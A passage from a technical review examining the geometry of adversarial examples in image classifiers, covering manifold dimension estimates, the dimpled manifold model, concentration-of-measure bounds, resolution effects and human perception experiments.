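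Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of shared directions. They computed the shortest attack on each of many photographs and found the 100 dimensions that best captured these attacks. A random vector of size 2,000 from those dimensions changed the network's label on nearly 38% of other photographs. At ImageNet size, 100 randomly chosen dimensions would typically capture only about 2.6% of the gradient's length, in line with the square-root rule and with a proof in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022).

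The perturbations also worked across networks. One built for VGG-19 changed between 54% and 74% of the labels on the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. On GoogLeNet, the perturbed photographs mostly received one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, though they did not measure them.

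### The pictures a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure such regions across the whole input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as every input that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $D$ is the input dimension and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. To collect examples for "cat", they begin with a picture in which every colour value is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then run an attacker's gradient search towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, and stop once the probability passes 90%.

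They estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ along the collection's principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals $D$ if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies in one. The other estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal, with a median ratio of 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. This method therefore underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples.

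The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that the gap gives rise to adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

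Salvatore and colleagues found a similar gap in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores a match by cosine similarity, which measures how closely its vectors for the picture and the caption point in the same direction. They searched for pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio of these pictures was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result.

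The gibberish result suggests that the large dimension has little to do with bedrooms or any other concept. The threshold of 0.6 is also an odd definition of what CLIP perceives, because it excludes ordinary photographs of cats from the "cat" set. Salvatore and colleagues report that a natural photograph typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a caption like "an image of a cat", compared with about 0.25 for white noise.

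### Whether the starting noise determines the dimension

In strict mathematical terms, every network's perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions if it contains any picture. This is because a network that is 95% confident in a picture is also more than 90% confident in every picture close enough to it, whichever way the two differ. The estimates instead measure how widely the sampled pictures spread, which can depend on where the search begins.

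Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. The estimate from a finite number of samples is slightly lower. For $N$ samples from a source with a true ratio of $P$, it comes out near

$$\frac{1}{1/P + 1/N}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples. With that many, untouched noise would score about 3,063, and they report about 3,060 for the standard network. At ImageNet size, a million samples of untouched noise would score about 131,000, and they report over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. The scores for standard networks are therefore almost exactly what the starting noise would give without a network.

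This is what we would expect if the search stops almost as soon as it starts, and other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that it does. The distance from the starting noise to the confident region falls towards zero for the networks with the highest dimensions, and the final images have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

Starting the search from photographs instead of noise would probably give a very different participation ratio for the same network. An attack on a standard network changes a photograph so little that the altered photographs would vary in nearly the same ways as the originals, so their participation ratio would stay near 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images but report only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them across networks.

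The search supports the conclusion that, for a standard network, a region of high confidence in any chosen class lies a short distance from almost any random image. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen early signs of this in 2014. Their CIFAR-10 network never labelled unmodified noise "airplane", but it did so 24.7% of the time after one gradient step. Averaged over the ten classes, one step produced the chosen label 75.3% of the time.

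The comparison with people is also uneven. It counts every input the network would accept, but only naturally occurring photographs for humans. People would confidently recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph covered with static. Nobody can run gradient ascent on a person, so the size of the equivalent human set remains unknown.

### A measurement that starts from photographs

An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), avoids the noise. They start at a training picture from outside the target class, choose a random flat subspace through it, and search only within that subspace for a picture that the network assigns to the target class. They raise the dimension of the subspace until the search typically reaches a target-class probability of 50%, and call that dimension $d^*$.

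Two flat subspaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, the dimension of the whole space. In ordinary space, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. So if random subspaces of dimension $d^*$ reliably meet the target region, the region's effective dimension is about $D - d^*$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this estimate was more than 3,000 for every class. Fort and colleagues found that using other kinds of starting point made no difference.

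The high dimension is therefore not only a product of starting from noise. A high effective dimension rules out scattered specks, which a random line would miss, but it does not determine how close the region is to the photographs or imply that the network is easy to attack. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is so far from every photograph that no small attack succeeds. A random line through a photograph will still cross that boundary unless the line runs parallel to it. The method would therefore give the far side close to the full 3,072 dimensions, the same as for a fragile classifier whose boundary is very close to the photographs.

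### Dimension and robustness across 18 networks

If large perceptual manifolds cause fragility, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and found that the more robust networks clearly tended to have smaller manifolds. The most robust had participation ratios of about 250. The squared distance the search covered from noise to a confident region also rose, from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional manifolds.

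Nearly all the samples looked like static, but some from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy were recognisable animals, so a step towards "deer" in this network is evidently related to what deer look like. The network's participation ratios for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were 140, 133 and 80.

The correlation does not show that lower dimension produces robustness, because robustness could instead lower the dimension and give the same trend. Suppose training has made a network's output change slowly as its input changes. Small attacks then fail, which raises robust accuracy. The search from noise must also move further to reach 90% confidence, so the final pictures keep less of their original noise, which lowers the participation ratio. The fixed threshold strengthens this effect, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test pictures they label correctly, while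 standard networks are often at least 95% confident. To reach 90% confidence, a robust network therefore needs a picture more convincing than a typical photograph.

One network in the comparison weakens the idea that robustness requires low dimension. It classifies 43.21% of test pictures correctly under attack (its robust accuracy), yet its participation ratios range from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". The pictures it confidently labels "frog" therefore spread out almost as widely as noise.

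Salvatore and colleagues support the causal reading with a toy model, in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in the input space. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of its radii. The first term comes from directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, so the distance shrinks as $d$ grows. At CIFAR-10 size, their example goes from a squared distance of about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the usual attack limit of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The model reproduces the trend without bringing the region within an attacker's reach.

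None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink its perceptual manifolds, so the results don't show whether shrinking them causes networks to resist attacks. Fort and colleagues also found the opposite trend, in which networks that were more accurate and more robust to natural corruption had class regions of higher dimension. Both findings can be true, since corruption and attack are different tests and the two groups measured dimension differently, but not if a single quantity called dimension governs every kind of robustness.

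### Whether attacks leave the data manifold

The boundary of a large misclassified region might cut across the data manifold, so that the smallest adversarial perturbation moves an image along the manifold towards another class. Or the boundary might lie almost parallel to the manifold, so that the smallest perturbation moves the image off the manifold.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the boundary runs alongside the manifold. They picture the manifold as a flat sheet of images suspended halfway up a box. The boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, rather than forming the vertical wall one might expect between the cats and the other images. It bends in shallow dimples to pass just below the cats and just above everything else. A cat image can therefore cross the boundary by moving a tiny distance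 down off the sheet, even though a real image of another class may be far away across the sheet.

They argue that training tends to produce this arrangement because it is easier to learn. The boundary starts in a random position, and each misclassified image pulls it closer to the sheet. Once it is near, gentle bends are enough to put neighbouring images of different classes on opposite sides. The network's output only has to change steeply as an input moves off the sheet. The idea resembles boundary tilting, except that the boundary can bend. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from 100 training images to the boundary fell during the early epochs and then stayed roughly constant, as the model predicts.

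The main prediction is that attacks run nearly perpendicular to the manifold. To test it, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each attack by the length of its projection onto the manifold. This ratio is 1 for an attack within the manifold and grows as the attack approaches perpendicular. A random direction also has a high ratio, about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for a manifold of dimension $k$ in $n$ dimensions.

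The first experiments used artificial images whose manifold was known exactly. The manifold had 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so a random direction would score 4.9. When the manifold was curved, the attacks scored well above that, at 32.8 and 18.1 in two versions of the test. When it was flat, they scored 1.0001, which means they hardly left the manifold. The flat result seems to conflict with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which leftover starting weights create off-manifold attacks on flat data. Smaller starting weights or weight decay might explain the difference.

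Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it. The dimensions in the table follow from the random ratios they report. The last column gives the length of an attack that must stay on the approximate manifold, divided by the length of an unrestricted attack.

| Images | Manifold dimension | Random ratio | Attack ratio | On-manifold attack length |
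|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but hardly more so than a random direction. They scored above chance only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The last column shows a similar result. By the square-root rule, confining an attack to a random subspace of the same dimension would lengthen it by the factor in the "random ratio" column, and the approximate manifold restricts an attacker about as much.

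Shamir and colleagues also report that the part of an attack within the manifold produces only 8%, 4% and 2% of the attack's effect on the output for the three collections. This adds little evidence beyond the ratios in the table, because if an attack follows the gradient of a nearly linear function, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The ratios imply shares of 7%, 3% and 3%.

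For real photographs, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the dimpled manifold model. Most of an attack's effect comes from off-manifold directions, largely because there are so many of them. Real networks do respond to these directions, since a classifier that ignored them would score near 1, as the flat artificial example did. But there is little evidence that the boundary lines up specifically with the manifold of real photographs.

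### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The strongest evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold also comes from artificial images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* used the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula. For each adversarial example, the researchers kept the font and letter fixed and varied the transformation to find the nearest image the formula could produce. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. The researchers found the same result for handwritten letters and digits, where they approximated the manifold near each image by its 50 nearest neighbours.

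High dimension also explains part of this result. The transformations of a letter vary in only a handful of ways, while the image has 784 values, so a random perturbation would also leave the manifold almost at a right angle. The experiment shows that attacks do not need to stay on the manifold, but not that they avoid it.

The same researchers also attacked networks without leaving the manifold. They fitted a separate generator to each class, which produces images from codes, and searched for changes to an image's code that would make the classifier mislabel the result. They define a true on-manifold adversarial example as a misclassified image whose original label is still the most probable one under the real data distribution. Such examples exist, but they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Their changes include a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar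 on a pullover, whereas the changes made by ordinary attacks look like random static.

A classifier that fails on an 8 without its tail has made an ordinary mistake on a plausible input. The paper therefore treats on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, and reports that training on them improves accuracy on ordinary test images. The coverage explanation still applies to them, except that the gap in coverage lies within the set of natural images instead of in the empty space around it.

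*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* used two other approximations of the manifold and reached a different conclusion about how common these errors are. Its on-manifold attacks on real images succeeded more often than its off-manifold ones, for both standard and adversarially trained networks. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold perturbations needed to be about four to six times as large as off-manifold ones. The two results need not conflict, because a success rate depends on how much change each attack is allowed to make, and a change of a given size in a generator's code has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

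Whether a perturbation counts as on-manifold or off-manifold also depends on how the manifold is defined. The ImageNet autoencoder allowed 3,584 dimensions, while estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension ranged from 26 to 43. If the true manifold had 43 dimensions, a random direction would score 59 instead of 6.5, and almost every perturbation would count as off-manifold, including camera noise. A looser approximation would classify some of those perturbations as on-manifold, even though the network stayed the same. Learned generators also make mistakes, and some of the supposedly on-manifold letters in the font experiment were misshapen in ways that no real font would be.

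### Which is sparse

Misclassified inputs are common even though the data are sparse. Attacks can transfer between models, be combined, and work on thousands of photographs. These results point to broad misclassified regions and don't fit a scatter of tiny pockets. Errors seem rare only because random steps from a natural image seldom cross the decision boundary.

The term "blind spot" is therefore misleading if it suggests a small gap in a well-mapped space, because the inputs that a network handles sensibly are the small set. This agrees with the coverage explanation's claim that training leaves behaviour in the rest of the space unconstrained. It does not explain why the errors lie so close to the photographs, since a region that fills half of the input space can begin right beside them or far away.

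## Whether high dimension alone makes such errors unavoidable

In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region fills half the volume, almost every point outside it is very close to it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If it applied to natural images, nearly every image would lie close to an error or a class boundary, regardless of the classifier or the amount of training data. This would explain adversarial examples without appealing to gaps in the training data.

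A sphere shows the effect most simply. Paint one half of a globe of radius 1 red, then extend the paint by a strip 0.05 wide. On an ordinary globe, the red share of the surface rises from 50% to 52.5%. For a sphere in $n$ dimensions and a strip of width $\epsilon$, the red share is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take from earlier work in geometry. In 3,072 dimensions, the same strip raises the red share to more than 98%. Nearly every point lies close to the equator, at a typical height of only about $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. Painting a more jagged half of the surface makes no difference. By an isoperimetric inequality, the strip around any region of that size covers at least as much.

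### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a problem whose geometry they knew exactly. The classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both with the same centre in 500 dimensions. The classes never overlap, and the points cover each sphere evenly.

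"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The experiment then used a gradient search that stayed on the sphere, so every altered point kept its true class and was as natural as any other. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

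Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000, and even at one in ten million the limit is only 0.23. The 60 networks trained for comparison, which used three architectures, came close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

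The limit does not force a classifier to make errors in the first place. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network, which squares its hidden units and therefore has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, it learned a perfect solution. With only a million points, more than half of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the correct range, yet 20 million test points again revealed no errors.

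For a random point on the inner sphere, the 500 values of $z_i^2$ average 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high are offset by low ones. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, where the other coefficients no longer compensate. The number of dimensions was the same in both cases, so the missing data caused the difference. High dimension meant that even a minute error rate put errors near every point, and it also made them hard to find by random testing.

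The training objective can also introduce adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training was still lowering the average loss, which can fall even as the number of errors rises.

High dimension constrains a classifier much less on handwritten digits than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. A convolutional network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The hypothetical set is so distant because it lies at the far end of a direction in which digits vary a lot. When they placed errors along a direction in which digits hardly vary, the set contained only one digit in 10,000 but lay just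 0.084 away from a digit on average. Concentration of measure therefore can't explain why the trained network's errors were five times closer than they had to be.

### From spheres to other spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half of them. In a concentrated space, $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows.

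Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier errs on a share of inputs larger than $\alpha(b)$, then at least half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Otherwise, more than half would lie farther than $b$ from every error, and the errors could make up a share of at most $\alpha(b)$. Because at least half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error, all but a share of at most $\alpha(b)$ lie within $b$ of that half, and therefore within $2b$ of an error.

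In many such spaces, typical points are about $n$ apart, but a distance of order $\sqrt{n}$ is enough for this argument. For example, if each input is a list of $n$ independent random values and distance is the number of values that differ, an attacker can push almost any input into an error by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ values.

The theorem assumes that the classifier already makes some errors and that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution. It needs the first assumption because Mahloujifar and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input. They leave open whether images form a concentrated space. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, since neighbours usually have similar values.

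Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for initial errors by asking only whether a small change can move an image out of its class. Each input value lies between 0 and 1, so the images fill a cube. The classifier must label every point in it, and the theorem covers any class to which the classifier gives at most half of the volume. Let $U$ be the peak density of that class, where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. A random image from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 size $\epsilon$, with probability at least

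$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a typo and corrects it.

The formula comes from a change of variables. If each $g$ is an independent standard normal number, replacing it with $\Phi(g)$ gives points spread evenly over the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so a move of length $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$ among the normal numbers becomes a move of at most $\epsilon$ in the cube. Among sets that hold half the normal probability, the one that expands least when all points within a given distance are added is the set on one side of a flat boundary. Expanding it by $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$ leaves a share $\Phi(-\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)$ out of reach. A standard estimate of that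 tail gives the fraction in the bound. Multiplying by $U$ allows for the worst case, in which the class is at its densest in the part that the attacker cannot reach.

For images of pure static, $U$ is 1, and an L2 change of 1 is enough to change the classifier's answer for at least 99.3% of them. This holds for every classifier and any number of pixels. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart at CIFAR-10 size. The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity limits. For example, if a classifier labels static by whether one particular value is above or below 0.5, an attacker limited to the usual 8/255 can change its answer only when that value is within 0.031 of the threshold, or for about 6% of images. An L2 change of 1 always suffices because the attacker can apply all of it to that value.

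### Why the bound does not reach photographs

The 8/255 limit permits an L2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. At that size, the bound guarantees nothing once the density $U$ exceeds about 146,000. For a class whose images were uniform random noise, except that 18 of their 3,072 values always fell in the darker half of the range, $U$ would already be $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. Natural images are far more restricted than that.

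If natural images lie on a thin manifold, their density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold with small random noise before applying the theorem, which makes $U$ finite but enormous. If the images vary in 20 directions and noise of up to 8/255 thickens them in the other 3,052, they fill roughly one part in $10^{3670}$ of the cube. The bound is then vacuous until $\epsilon$ reaches about 52, almost the full diagonal of the cube.

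*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that concentration arguments rely on most points in a high-dimensional blob lying near its surface, so they do not apply if natural images sit near the centre.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all its images lie in a tiny volume. This sense of the word is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which concerns spread-out probability, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

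Robustness requires localisation. If a classifier withstands every L2 change of size $\epsilon$ to an image, that image must lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. Almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume is close to its edge, so very little lies that far inside. At least one class must therefore have nearly all of its images in a volume of order $e^{-n\epsilon}$.

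Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny volume. Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, except for a small share of images. A classifier can then assign every point within $\epsilon$ of a class's images to that class.

In one example, the images of one class lie within 0.1 of a pole of a high-dimensional sphere, with their distances from the pole spread evenly, and the images of the other class cover the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it, however many dimensions the sphere has. High dimension alone therefore cannot make adversarial examples unavoidable. However, the theorem does not show how to find the robust classifier, and training may miss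 it.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised real image classes are. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes earlier methods for estimating a dataset's concentration and, from it, the best robustness any classifier could achieve. Studies using such methods had measured MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a single size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary, and computed

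$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The corresponding boxes fill about one part in $10^{1067}$ and one part in $10^{34900}$ of the cube. The boxes for food pictures and AI-generated pictures shrank in the same way. These estimates require at least as many pictures as dimensions, so the researchers made 30,000 or more per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Each seed class had only 300 originals. The largest size has 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of pictures, so the method probably underestimates the volumes there, which may account for some of the rise in $\lambda$.

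The conclusion does not depend on the exact values. With $\lambda = 0.80$, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous until the mean squared change per value reaches about 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. Actual attacks on these networks needed less than a hundredth of that change.

### What happens as resolution rises

An empty bound doesn't show whether high-resolution networks are more fragile in practice. To test this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, four resolutions and three picture collections. The tasks were to identify 30 kinds of food, to identify vegetable seeds, and to tell which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each network, they found the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

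The table shows the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution for two of the collections. The last two columns give the mean squared change as a typical change per value, on a scale of 0 to 255, and as a total L2 size.

| Pictures | Pixels per side | Mean squared change | Typical change per value | Total L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Food | 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
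| Food | 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Food | 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 64 | 0.0000711 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| AI-generated | 128 | 0.0000375 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| AI-generated | 256 | 0.00000648 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| AI-generated | 400 | 0.00000308 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

As the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels wide, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold for food and 23-fold for AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this as a curse of dimensionality. But the number of inputs rose 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the total L2 size, which is the square root of the number of inputs times the mean squared change, grew for both kinds of picture. Among individual networks, it grew for all 16 on food but fell for seven of the 16 on AI-generated pictures.

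Whether higher resolution made the networks more fragile depends on the measure used. Measured by the change per value, they became easier to fool. When a person views both versions at the same size on a screen, this measure is the better guide to how visible the attack is, though still rough because the eye blends neighbouring pixels.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues supports the same choice of measure. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness then grows by a factor of $b$ in L2 size, while the change per value stays the same. So if the L2 size of the perturbation needed to fool a network grows more slowly than the side of the picture, the network is falling behind the best achievable robustness.

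This is because a classifier can average each block before doing anything else. Averaging turns a perturbation of L2 size $\eta$ on the large picture into one of at most $\eta/b$ on the small picture. For the food pictures, this suggests that a 400-pixel classifier could match the 64-pixel one by shrinking its input first, and an attacker would then need a perturbation of L2 size about 12. The best network trained at 400 pixels failed at 5.2. Shrinking would reduce accuracy somewhat, since the low-resolution networks typically made more mistakes on unaltered pictures. But the additional inputs don't make the extra fragility unavoidable; it comes from how the network uses them.

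The networks built on CLIP complicate the experiment because they resized every picture to 224 by 224, so their input had the same number of dimensions at every resolution. On food pictures, the mean squared change for the undefended CLIP network still fell 6.5-fold as resolution increased. An attacker who controls 400 by 400 pixels can produce finer patterns in the resized picture than one who controls 64 by 64, which may explain part of the trend.

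Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets with almost the same number of dimensions. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-10 images being more complex, and so less tightly localised, than digits.

### Fragility before training begins

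Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that extra resolution should help a classifier, so they looked for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the networks. They traced part of it to the random weights a network has before training.

Consider a single unit that adds up $d$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Designers usually draw these weights with a variance proportional to $1/d$, which keeps the unit's output on the same scale whatever the picture size. With a variance of exactly $1/d$, the average magnitude of a weight is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$. A fast gradient sign attack of size $\epsilon$ per input therefore changes the output by about

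$$d \cdot \epsilon \cdot \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{d}} = 0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

At the 8/255 limit, this is about 1.4 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 9.7 for a 224 by 224 one. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to $d$ itself, because they kept the average weight magnitude fixed as the image grew.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root rule holds for untrained deep networks, fully connected or convolutional, almost regardless of their architecture. The proof assumes independent random weights and ReLU units that block half of their inputs whatever the weights are. The L2 length of the gradient does not depend on $d$, so an attack with a fixed total L2 size would be no more effective on a larger picture. The growth with $\sqrt{d}$ appears because a fixed limit per value allows a larger total change when there are more values.

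Training changes the weights and breaks the assumption of independence, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds inputs without adding information, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images was the same at all sizes, but the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it. The attacks were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255, so the experiment shows how steep the networks are close to an image but is weaker evidence about larger attacks.

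Adversarial training acts here as regularisation, a penalty that steers training towards simpler solutions. For small perturbations, it is equivalent to penalising large gradients with respect to the input. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened it, vulnerability depended less on image size, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy barely fell at first, but began to suffer at about the point where the dependence was nearly gone. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same for all image sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the enlarged images back to 32 by 32 pixels.

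On about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training achieved a better trade-off with the original 256-pixel versions, which contain real fine detail, than with smaller copies. More dimensions can therefore help a network resist attacks if they carry information and training controls the gradient.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew with $\sqrt{d}$. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial behaviour away from the training points. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern. It resembles the leftover starting weights in the linear example, except that here the effect also appears on ordinary new images, not only where there is no data.

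### Human and monkey vision

People also classify high-dimensional inputs, since each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If high dimension alone were enough to cause this fragility, small changes should mislead people as readily as they mislead networks. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as an example of a classifier with good, though imperfect, robustness, but they do not test it. Experimenters cannot compute a gradient through a brain, so they have had to craft perturbations on artificial networks and test whether these also mislead people.

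Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked a group of ten networks at once, after adding a stage that imitates the blurring of the eye. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations, which changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, shifted people's answers towards the class the attacker wanted. Turning a perturbation upside down kept its strength but spoiled its fit with the picture, and it then had less effect. The shift was modest, and people given enough time could still recognise the pictures.

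In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. So people are sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but their slight preference is a much smaller effect than a network's confident wrong label.

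Attacks designed on ordinary networks may just work poorly on people. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people images with perturbations crafted on either ordinary or adversarially trained networks and asked what kind of animal they saw. Perturbations from ordinary networks hardly affected the answers at L2 sizes up to about 30. Perturbations of the same size from adversarially trained networks often changed what people reported seeing and could steer them towards a chosen category.

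Human category boundaries therefore lie closer to natural photographs than earlier experiments suggested, but they still appear to be much further away than those of an ordinary network. On a 224 by 224 picture, a change of L2 size 30, spread evenly, alters each value by about 20 out of 255. That size is about 150 times the one estimated earlier for an attack on CaffeNet tailored to a single photograph. A better search might find smaller changes that work on people, so these experiments give only an upper limit on the distance. They are tentative evidence that high dimension alone is not enough to cause the fragility seen in ordinary networks.

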